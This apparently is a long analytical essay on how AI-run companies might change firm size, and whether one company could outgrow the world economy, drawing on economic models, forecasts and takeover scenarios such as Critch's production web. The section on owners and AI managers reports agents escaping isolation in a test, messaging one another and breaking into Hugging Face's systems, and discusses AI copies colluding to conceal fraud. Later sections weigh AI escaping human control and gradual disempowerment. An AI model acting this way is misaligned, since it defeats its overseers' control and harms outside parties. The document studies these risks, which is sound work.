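The story is explicitly not a prediction. A reader commented that management consists of many tasks, which AI will probably take over at different times. For example, small companies that can't afford a project manager might accept a mediocre AI one long before anyone trusts AI with strategy.

### Why better managers run bigger companies

The largest companies in the story grow into conglomerates, because they have the most data on what good management looks like. Economists have a simple model of why better management leads to larger companies. Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, assumed that people differ in managerial talent, and worked out who would become a manager and how many workers each manager would employ. In a basic version of this span-of-control model, a company's output is:

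output = z × n^0.8

Here z is the manager's skill and n is the number of workers. The exponent is below 1 because managers have limited attention, so doubling the workforce raises output by only about 74%. The company should hire until one more worker adds just enough output to cover the wage. An extra worker adds 0.8 × z / n^0.2, and setting this equal to the wage gives the best size:

n = (0.8 × z / wage)^5

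The table compares two managers, with output and profit measured in workers' salaries.

| | Skill of 2.5 | Skill of 3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of workers | 32 | 243 |
| Output | 40 | 304 |
| Profit before paying the manager | 8 | 61 |

The second manager is 50% more skilled but should run a company about 7.6 times as large (1.5^5), and makes 7.6 times the profit. *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings* (Rosen, 1982) reached a similar conclusion for companies with several layers of management, where a good decision at the top improves the work of everyone below.

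The result is very sensitive to the exponent. The same improvement in skill makes the best size 3.9 times larger if the exponent is 0.7 and 58 times larger if it is 0.9. Nobody knows what the exponent would be for a company run by AI.

### When rivals can rent the same manager

The calculation also assumes that the company can hire as many workers as it likes at a fixed wage and sell everything they make at a fixed price. That is reasonable if only one company has the better manager. If every rival rents the same AI, they will all want 7.6 times as many workers, and there aren't enough people. Competition for staff then raises wages by 50%, which returns the ratio of skill to wage to its original value, so the best size is 32 again.

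If the workers are also AI, companies can run more copies of them. Output then grows and its price falls, which limits the size of each company just as a higher wage would. Whether the workers are human or AI, no company pulls ahead of the others, and most of the gain goes to workers or customers.

A cheap AI manager could make companies smaller. In this model, profit before paying the manager is always a quarter of the wage bill. If anyone can rent the AI and start a company, new companies will appear until that profit just covers the rent. The best company size is 32 workers when the rent equals eight salaries, but four workers when it equals one.

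To outgrow its rivals, a company would therefore need something they couldn't rent. Patel expects this to be private data and the models trained on it. For instance, General Motors could rent engineers as good as Tesla's, but it would still lack Tesla's driving software and the data used to train it.

### What would remove the limit on size

Patel's argument depends partly on better managers, but he also thinks that AI copies could work together without the misunderstandings that slow down large human organisations. In Lucas's terms, AI would raise the exponent as well as z.

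Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate these two effects. The three work at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded. In their model, competence is how well workers do their tasks, and coordination is how well they work together as the company grows. Better competence raises output per worker by the same proportion at every size. New companies can enter freely, so competition favours the size with the highest output per worker, and competence alone doesn't change that size. Better coordination does. In their main example, the best size is:

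best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

The value 1.75 is only illustrative. At a coordination level of 0.75, the level assigned to most of the human workers, the best company size is 6 workers. It rises to about 17 at 0.9 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, output per worker keeps rising however large the company gets, and in a large enough market, one giant company ends up with almost all production.

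The change could come suddenly. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the best size for a company, but the improvement would barely show up in tests of how well a single AI does its tasks. Imas and colleagues stress that this is a property of their model, not a forecast. They expect regulation, limited capacity, rigid supply contracts and competition among AI providers to prevent a single giant company in practice.

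Today's agents are well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team increases output by only about 40% to 60%. The estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is often why people use many agents.

A company that kept some human managers would also be limited by how many subordinates each could supervise. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), AI takes over routine supervision, but some decisions still need a person. If each subordinate needs at least 2% of a manager's time, however good the AI is, one manager can't supervise more than 50. The 2% is only an example, and the paper also assumes its minimums without measuring them.

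### How much a headquarters can know

The classic objection to running a very large organisation from the centre comes from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that nobody could plan an economy efficiently because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Much of it is about particular times and places, and people often can't put it into words. Prices let people act on this knowledge anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and buyers everywhere use less, even though most have never heard of the mine.

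Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens both parts of this argument. It can turn local experience into data that headquarters can use, and it can process far more of that data than a person can.

They test the idea with a model of a headquarters and its local managers, such as people who run cafés. Central ownership improves coordination but gives the managers less reason to make an effort, because they no longer own what they build up. Suppose there are 100 cafés, and an independent manager gets a fifth as much from extra effort as one working with headquarters. If headquarters can process information about only ten cafés, central ownership is sure to be better only when coordination makes each manager's effort more than 12 times as valuable. If it can handle all 100, about 1.2 times as valuable is enough.

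Headquarters took over many local decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that the share of American retail held by single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. They predict larger companies and less freedom for local managers.

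Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that AI could also move knowledge the other way, from headquarters to independent businesses. A café chain's headquarters knows a lot about marketing, forecasting and supply chains. If AI gave an independent owner the same skills, the owner would have less reason to join a chain. This depends on small businesses having access to good AI, which is more likely if several labs compete or some models are open.

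AI can't collect knowledge that doesn't exist yet, such as how customers will react to a product that nobody has sold. Patel accepts a version of this point. He writes that internal planning may be faster than a market, but a company still needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans were good. A company that made everything itself would also have no outside prices to compare with its own costs. Hayek's objection is therefore strong against a single company replacing the whole economy, but much weaker against companies several times larger than today's.

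### Copies that make the same mistakes

Suppose each of a hundred branch managers has a 5% chance of misjudging next season's demand. If they judge independently, about five branches will order the wrong stock. If all hundred are copies of one AI working from similar data, there may be a 95% chance that none of them gets it wrong and a 5% chance that they all do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the copies are far more likely to bankrupt the company.

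*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) warns that the same thing could happen across many companies that use one model. It compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off the value of shares in 15 minutes. Share prices recovered most of the loss within the hour, but a bad factory or acquisition is much harder to undo.

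Copies of one AI also lack the variety of a human team. In an example from Imas and colleagues, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. Overall competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, a kind of average weighted toward the lower score, so each person alone scores only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 for each skill and scores 5 overall. An AI that scored 4 for both skills would beat every individual, but a company of its copies would still score only 4, less than the mixed team.

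Patel's answer to the lack of variety would be to copy a whole team of different specialists. That would provide the missing skills, but specialists distilled from the same central model might still share its blind spots. A company could also use models from several labs to check one another, but this wouldn't catch every mistake, since all seven models in Andon Labs' hiring test initially recommended the same doubtful applicant. Copying does make mistakes easier to correct, because once somebody finds one, the company can fix every copy at once, whereas people have to learn individually.

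### Owners and their AI managers

Patel thinks conflicting goals would disappear inside the company because no employee would have private interests. But he expects a worse conflict between the AI managers and the shareholders, because the managers would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know as little as they do now.

Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI to writing a contract. Neither can cover every situation in advance, so owners can't be sure what the AI will pursue when something unexpected happens. Copies of an AI could also cooperate on something their owners never wanted. Imas and colleagues describe a July 2026 case in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test. The agents developed false shared beliefs about how the test would be graded, and about 700 of them took part in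 breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Shareholders have always overseen managers who know more than they do by looking at profits, paying auditors and voting out directors. With an AI manager, they could also replay a decision under different conditions, as Andon Labs did when its agent recommended firing someone, or have another lab's model examine the accounts.

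A large fraud in a human company usually requires many people to keep quiet, and sometimes one of them talks. Copies of an AI with the same aim would have little reason to report one another. Replacing the AI would also be more drastic than dismissing a chief executive, since the same model might be doing every other job in the company. Owners could reduce both problems by using several different models, but they would lose some of the easy communication between copies that is supposed to make the company efficient.

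### AI also makes markets cheaper to use

Patel uses Coase's theory to predict larger companies, but the same theory predicts smaller ones if AI cuts the cost of using markets more than the cost of organising work inside a company. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to lower the costs of finding a supplier, communicating and drawing up contracts. Horton's reason, given in slides for the paper, is that many of these costs are for labour, which AI makes cheaper.

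*Going Headless?* (2026) applies this to companies that sell complete AI systems for fields such as law and accounting. Suppose a law firm can buy a package for $100,000, or buy the parts for $70,000 and pay $50,000 to have them connected. The package is cheaper than the $120,000 total for the parts. If an agent can connect the parts for $10,000, that total falls to $80,000, and the firm has less reason to buy the package. The seller can then charge extra only for the parts that remain hard to connect.

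AI can reduce how much control managers lose at each level of a company. If 90% of an instruction's intent survives each level, 59% is left after five levels. Raising the survival rate at each level to 98% leaves 90%. *The Headless Firm* (2026) concludes that AI will push some companies to shrink and others to grow. Companies will buy more from outside where knowledge goes out of date quickly, while large companies could grow further in more stable industries.

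Two companies that use the same model could communicate almost as easily as two departments of one company, but each would still have reasons to hide its costs and plans from the other. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to create new problems in markets, such as congestion and prices that are deliberately hard to compare. Large companies will therefore probably keep an advantage in work that requires sharing secrets.

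### Small companies so far

Early data mostly show AI making young companies smaller. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, studied American startups first funded between 2020 and 2024, including nearly 2,900 from the startup programme Y Combinator, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* Companies built around AI had 25% fewer employees than other startups of the same age in the same industry. Their shares of managers and entry-level staff were each about 15% lower. Investors valued both groups similarly, so the AI companies were worth about a third more per employee. But enthusiasm for AI may have raised their valuations, which are a poor measure of output.

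A study of nearly 95,000 American startups founded before ChatGPT's release provides a better comparison because it follows the same companies over time. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026) reports that the startups whose work AI could most easily do cut their staff by about 8% after the release and became more productive. The number of active startups in the most exposed industries rose by about 7%. These changes nearly cancel out (0.92 × 1.07 ≈ 0.98), and the researchers found no overall loss of jobs.

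Managers were less likely than junior staff to lose their jobs in these startups, but Kim and Koning found fewer managers in companies built around AI. Both findings could be true if existing companies keep their managers and new ones hire fewer.

Shortwave, which makes AI email tools, shrank from 15 employees to six, according to The Star's *Built to stay small* (2025). Its founder parted with people who didn't use AI well enough and planned to hire a few more employees.

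A company can have a small staff without being automated. In 1997 the United States had 15.4 million businesses with no employees, nearly three times the number with employees, and most were people working for themselves. A startup that rents a model instead of hiring writers also looks smaller, while the lab that supplies the model grows. Imas and colleagues suggest comparing what companies spend on AI with what they spend on staff. By that measure, even a company with thousands of employees, such as Anthropic, can be highly automated.

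## Whether one company could outgrow the rest of the economy

To produce most of the world's output, a company would have to grow faster than the rest of the economy for years. It could become highly automated and very rich without reaching that share if everyone else grew almost as fast.

In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether something like this could happen. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts and adds a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

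Yudkowsky thought a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Once an AI was good enough at designing AI, each improvement would help it find the next, and the project might reach superintelligence before anyone else could respond. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in how many further fissions each fission causes can determine whether the reaction dies out or keeps doubling.

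Hanson replied that progress mostly comes from many small innovations by different groups, which trade with and copy one another. Farming and industry both sped up growth enormously, but no single farm or factory took over the world. He expected AI to speed up a large part of the economy at once.

So far the competition looks more like what Hanson expected, since the leading labs need enormous amounts of data and computing power and stay within months of one another. But he also expected AI to depend more on gradually accumulating specialised tools and knowledge, whereas a few general training methods now produce models that write code, prove theorems and redesign circuits.

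### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, have developed the argument further. They distinguish three feedback loops. In the first, AI finds better algorithms, which make AI more capable on the same chips. In the second, AI designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories.

The loops have very different delays. A lab can test a new algorithm within days and use it in a model within months. A new chip design still takes months to manufacture, and new chip factories take years to build. The software loop would therefore probably speed up first. It is also the only one a lab can run mostly by itself, because the other two need suppliers such as TSMC and ASML, which would want a share of the profit.

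Whether the software loop accelerates depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose a lab takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its software. If each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the first ten doublings take about four and a half years. If each takes 20% more time, they take about 26 years.

In a conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that this loop could run for long on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Supporters answer that smarter researchers use chips more efficiently. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that algorithms account for about half of the growth in AI since 2020. But researchers found those algorithms while their supply of chips was growing fast, so the record doesn't show what they could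 have done without more chips.

Forethought calls the physical counterpart of all this an industrial explosion. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill divide it into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then robots and factories build more of themselves without human help, and eventually machines build products with atomic precision, which is far beyond any current factory.

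### Whether one country could do it

Davidson first worked out the argument for countries, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes forever. Davidson thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes here to include the automation of physical work, would end this pattern. An economy could then turn its output into more labour by building AI and robots, so a larger economy would grow faster. His charts use this equation:

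output after t years = Y / (1 − k × Y × t)

Here Y is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current output. If k is 0.001, economies with outputs of 60 and 40 units initially grow at 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
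| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can describe only part of any real growth path. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow together as one economy. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the US might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%.

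No country makes everything it needs. America would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. That would be a terrible loss today, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months.

Davidson is more convinced by the objection that countries that are behind can copy the leader. DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on American techniques, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. To stop this, the leading country would have to block many of its own companies' most profitable exports. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only by making a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A reader disagreed in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow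 the rest of the world?*. The reader thought that once AI does all the research, no human employees will know the secrets, and that AI systems would be much easier to keep from leaking than a whole industry of people.

A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

### What changes when it is a company

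In some ways a company has an easier task than a country. The American government would have to restrain hundreds of businesses that want to sell abroad, while a company can refuse any sale that would help its rivals catch up. But a company starts much smaller, and it depends on a government that can regulate it, break it up or seize its factories.

Davidson considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that one company will outgrow the rest of the world economy. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by being the first to automate its research and then buying most of the world's AI chips, by lobbying for favourable rules, or by sabotaging competitors.

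It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and power plants. Davidson puts the current total at about $400 trillion, so the company couldn't buy its way to half even by spending $1 trillion a year. It would have to own capital that reproduced itself. If it started with $1 trillion of such capital and had nine months before a rival caught up, the capital would have to double every month:

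$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

Davidson thinks such fast growth is unlikely immediately after AGI. He estimates a doubling time of about a year, so the nine months would become nearly nine years, and the company would have to keep its monopoly throughout. He later added that the company might already have far better AI than the first AGI by the time it began building, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

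### How long half the economy would take

The same kind of calculation works for output. Suppose a company produces 0.1% of the world's output and doubles its production every year, while the rest of the economy grows at 3%. The company reaches half when its growth has made up the initial gap of 999 to 1:

(2 / 1.03)^t = 999, so t ≈ 10.4 years

| Year | Company's share of world output |
|---|---|
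| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.7% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 12 | 74% |
| 15 | 95% |

For most of that decade, the company would look like a large but ordinary success. The time it took to reach half of world output would depend far more on its growth rate than on its starting size. If it began with 1% of world output, it would reach half only three and a half years sooner. If it grew at 50% a year, the company in the table would need about 18 years, and at 10% it would need more than a century.

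World output is around $120 trillion a year, so 0.1% of it is about $120 billion, at least four times what Anthropic currently adds. Nvidia is already past 0.1%, with a gross profit of almost 0.3% of world output, and its revenue has about doubled in a year. If Nvidia kept growing at that rate, it would reach half of world output in about nine years. At the 75% growth it forecasts for its next fiscal year, it would take about 11 years.

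It is absurd to assume that growth rates like these can last, so these dates don't make it likely that Nvidia will get there. In the final year before reaching half, the company in the table would have to add production worth two-thirds of everything the world makes today. It would need enough factories, energy and raw materials to do that, and customers with enough money to buy the output.

### Why unlimited AI might only double output

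Economists often describe such shortages with a formula that combines two inputs:

output = (½ × A^ρ + ½ × B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Let A be the amount of intellectual work that AI does, and B everything else that production needs, such as physical labour, machines and energy. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. The substitution parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is 1, they are interchangeable, and the lower ρ is, the less one can make up for a shortage of the other.

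With ρ at −1, the formula becomes 2AB / (A + B). If B stays at 1, increasing AI (A) from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1.82, and increasing it to 1,000 raises output to 1.998. No amount of AI can raise output above 2, because each unit of B can use only a limited amount of thinking.

| ρ | Output with 100 times as much AI | Output with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 4 |
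| 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 30 | No limit |

Nobody knows the right value for a superintelligence. It might find new ways to use existing machines and workers, which would raise B without anyone building anything. The equal weights are also only an example.

The formula also implies that a company that owns the AI can end up with a smaller share of income as the amount of AI grows. If competition sets the prices and ρ is −1, the company gets half of all income at the start. With 100 times as much AI, it gets about 1%, and the owners of the scarce input get the rest. A monopolist could avoid this by keeping its AI scarce, but then output wouldn't rise as much.

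### What robots would change

Robots could remove this ceiling by doing the physical work, so that B grows too. If both inputs double, output doubles whatever the value of ρ. When ρ is below zero, growth eventually settles at the rate of the slower-growing input. An economy in which AI doubled every month and robots doubled every year would end up doubling every year.

Robot production is already growing fairly quickly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* looked at how much sudden demand has sped up production of other goods, for example during the Second World War and for drones after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, growth rates rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar boost would let production of four-legged robots double every 5 to 8 months, and production of more established types every 10 to 16 months. Epoch AI isn't sure whether these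 precedents are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots.

This roughly supports Davidson's estimate of a year, but not the monthly doubling his nine-month race would require. A factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and more than two years in most Western countries. A company could therefore complete one generation of new factories in nine months, or perhaps two if it built much faster than anyone does now. To double nine times in that period, its machines would have to reproduce in a completely different way.

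Today's robot makers rely on human workers and on motors, chips and batteries from other companies, so their output can double without robots building anything. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, the economist Philip Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. One useful sign would be a steady fall in the human labour needed to make each new robot, including the labour at every supplier.

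Even fully automated factories would eventually run short of energy, minerals or land. That limit may be far off, but it would come sooner for a company that had to get permits for every mine and power line.

### Trade shares the gains

The 10.4-year calculation assumes that the rest of the economy keeps growing at 3%, but it would probably grow faster if the company were selling it the best AI in the world.

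Davidson describes a German factory that follows instructions from an American superintelligence. Suppose this raises the value the factory adds from €100 million to €300 million a year. A lab without competitors might charge almost all of the €200 million gain, while competing labs would leave most of it to the factory. Either way, the new machines are in Germany, where they can produce more machines.

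The more its customers gain, the longer the company needs to outgrow them:

| Growth in the rest of the economy | Years for the company to reach half |
|---|---|
| 3% | 10.4 |
| 20% | 13.5 |
| 50% | 24 |
| 100% | Never |

Davidson leaves open the possibility that a lab could use its income to buy the factories. But the owners would know that AI was about to make their factories much more valuable, and would ask for a price that reflected this. The lab could instead stop selling and build everything itself, but it would then lose its largest source of income just when it needed money for factories, and the two-input formula would fully apply to it.

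A monopolist might sell advice that raises output today while refusing to help anyone make robots. It could even instruct its AI not to help customers copy its technology. These limits would be hard to enforce, because much of the knowledge used to make better cars also helps in making better robots.

### The robot economy in AI 2027

The best-known story about such a takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional lab called OpenBrain, whose competitors are 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain's AI speeds up AI research until it becomes superintelligent. It then directs the construction of robot factories in special economic zones, where the government has lifted many of the rules that slow down building.

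According to Astral Codex Ten, sceptics usually mention two kinds of bottleneck. Compute might slow progress in AI itself, while regulation and construction times might slow its effects on the economy. The zones address only part of the second kind, because lifting the rules helps with permits, but construction and equipment delivery still take time. A company also can't create such a zone on its own. OpenBrain's factories depend on a government that wants them, so the scenario is only partly about a company outgrowing everyone else.

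The forecast dates moved later at first and have since moved earlier. AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event the scenario places in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen 46 months after publication, in early 2029. By the middle of 2026 the group had slightly shortened its timelines, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* reports that Kokotajlo moved his baseline for an intelligence explosion to 2027 after METR's November study of Anthropic.

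All of this concerns software. The predictions for 2025 cover a period long before the robot factories appear in the story, so grading them reveals little about how fast a superintelligence could build.

### Who would own the capital

Even if no company ever came close to producing half of world output, a small group of people could own most of that output through shares in many companies. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect this to happen under full automation unless governments redistribute wealth. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn better returns.

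Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income has fluctuated between 20% and 40% in rich countries. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the American economy, which means ρ is below zero in the formula above.

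They expect this correction to fail once robots can do all the work. More capital would no longer require more workers, so its return would stay high and its share of income would rise towards 100%. Differences in saving would then have a much larger effect on wealth. Two people might start with equal fortunes, one reinvesting 90% of her returns and the other 50%. After 30 years, the first would be 1.8 times as rich as the second if capital earned 5% a year, and 86 times as rich if it earned 50%.

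The rich may also have access to better investments. Private companies, which most people can't buy shares in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. A founder without inherited money can still become rich by building a company that takes business from older ones. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI does the entrepreneur's work too, because the AI will belong to people who already have capital.

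Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise to perhaps 60% or 70%, but sees no good reason to expect 100%. It would reach 100% only if investors found it worthwhile to build more machines no matter how many already existed. Investors want a return of perhaps 3% to 5% a year after covering their machines' loss in value, and rapid progress increases that loss by making AI obsolete sooner.

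To illustrate his point with the formula, let A now be capital and B labour, with ρ at 0.5, so that capital can replace labour fairly easily. As capital accumulates, the yearly return on an extra unit falls from 50% towards 25%, but never below. If machines lose 15% of their value each year and savers want 5%, investors need a return of 20%. The return is always higher than that, so they keep investing, and capital's share of income approaches 100%. If machines lose 30% a year, investors need 35%. They stop adding capital once there is about six times as much as at the start, when it earns 71% of all income. Workers get the other 29%, but the economy is three times as large, so their total pay is 75% higher than at the start.

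Albrecht grants that robots might also make replacement machines cheaper, which would have the opposite effect. The outcome therefore depends on how large each effect is, which nobody has measured.

People may also keep paying for some human work even if a robot could do it. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel raises the "relational sector" as one thing that might stay scarce. It includes work such as care, teaching and live performance, where customers value having a person do it. Such work could keep wages from disappearing without slowing down the robots. Patel argued in a reply to critics that sports and restaurants shouldn't hold up building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that would collect most of a star's energy.

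Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but finds it absurd to assume that people will still own the capital, control the AI and have secure property rights once machines do everything better. He asks why AI systems wouldn't come to own or control the capital instead. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law against a superintelligence to waving a handwritten claim of ownership at the sea.

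That is a strong objection if AI escapes human control. If it doesn't, people or AI that obeys them would still enforce property law, and Trammell and Patel's question about who owns the machines would matter a great deal. Their spiral is a takeover in the second sense, by income, while Mowshowitz worries about the third, in which people no longer run the economy.

### How soon people expect it

Forecasters disagree most about the software loop. In the November 2026 conversation with Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040.

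Others are closer to Kokotajlo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. According to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models are less productive because they learn poorly, and that people are wrong to think a system like GPT-6 can already automate all office work.

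Mowshowitz thinks many people changed their forecasts too much after the METR report. He advises being ready for both a chaotic 2027 and a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal.

These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and a company could have superintelligent software for years before it had enough factories to outgrow the rest of the economy. Erdil expects AI to be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. Building a robot factory without people is much harder, and his median forecast for full automation is 13 years later.

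## An economy of many AI-run companies

People could lose control of the economy even if thousands of AI-run companies competed fiercely and none had market power. This would be a takeover in the third sense.

### The production web

The best-known version of this scenario is the "production web", which the AI researcher Andrew Critch described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). It unfolds roughly like this:

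1. Several technology companies sell software that studies a firm's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them.
2. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry automates its management, sometimes including the chief executive.
3. The most automated firms can negotiate faster, and they trade more and more with one another. Between them they cover materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so eventually they need nothing from other companies.
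4. One of these firms develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
5. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that the firms have harmed consumers.
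6. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them content. When people finally agree that something is wrong, they depend too much on the firms to shut them down. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Nobody chooses the goals these companies end up with. During the early years, their software learned what counted as good business, and its goals are too complicated for people to understand. The closest simple description is that each company tries to produce as much as it can.

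Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In the fastest version, trading programs give away so many houses and cars within a year that hardly anyone wants to stop them.

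Critch compares the firms in his story to friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a window, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Competition keeps the firms automating in the same way, because a firm that stops loses business to one that continues. Making one company or AI system safe would therefore not be enough. Critch recommends both reducing the pressure to compete and giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside.

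The first two steps are fairly easy to imagine, although agents like Luna are still too unreliable for them. The third is harder to imagine because companies that needed nothing from outside would have to make their own chips, for instance, which no country can currently do alone. The last step is the most speculative, since people could lose the ability to direct companies long before those companies threatened the air supply, if they ever did.

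### What human approval costs

The second step depends on how much a company loses by keeping people in charge. Suppose two companies each have $100 million and invest all of it in one deal after another. A deal takes 20 days and earns 1%. The first company's AI acts alone. At the second, a person approves every deal, which takes two more days and costs 0.05% of the money involved, or $50,000 at the start. The second company therefore earns 0.95% every 22 days:

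growth without approval = 1.01^(365/20) − 1 ≈ 19.9% a year

growth with approval = 1.0095^(365/22) − 1 ≈ 17.0% a year

After ten years the cautious company has about $480 million and the other has about $615 million. The cautious company has still grown to nearly five times its original size.

Now suppose customers and suppliers are AI-run too, so a deal takes only two days and earns 0.1%. The first company still grows by about 20% a year. The second company's reviewer still adds two days to each deal and costs 0.05%, so the company makes half as many deals and earns half as much on each.

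| | 20-day deals, all approved | 2-day deals, all approved | 2-day deals, one in 20 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth without approval | 19.9% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Yearly growth with approval | 17.0% | 4.7% | 18.5% |
| Cautious company's share of the two companies' capital after ten years | 44% | 20% | 47% |

The same approval rule puts a company at a much greater disadvantage once everyone else speeds up. But as the last column shows, the company can avoid most of that disadvantage by having people review only one deal in 20. It would have to pick the right deals to review, and a series of small decisions can still add up to something no reviewer would have approved.

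Human approval also prevents mistakes. With 20-day deals, it pays for itself if the AI acting alone would lose more than about 2.4% of the company's capital each year to errors that a person would catch. Today's agents, such as those in Andon Labs' shops, may well lose that much. As AI improves, reviewers will find fewer errors, and owners will be more tempted to stop using reviewers.

### When institutions stop needing people

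Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to governments and culture. They think institutions serve people reasonably well partly because institutions need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People who are treated badly can strike, resign, emigrate or refuse to fight, so even a selfish government has reasons to keep them fairly happy.

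Suppose a government raises $80 billion a year by taxing wages. If a tenth of the workers strike for a year or emigrate, it loses about $8 billion. Then AI replaces the workers, and the government collects the $80 billion from five AI companies instead. A similar protest would now cost it almost nothing, while losing one of the companies would cost it about $16 billion a year. People may still be able to vote, but the government has much less to fear from ignoring them.

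Many states that live on oil revenue depend little on their citizens' work and give them little say. Norway, an encouraging exception, was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. That suggests good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, although Norway still needs its citizens for nearly everything except the oil money.

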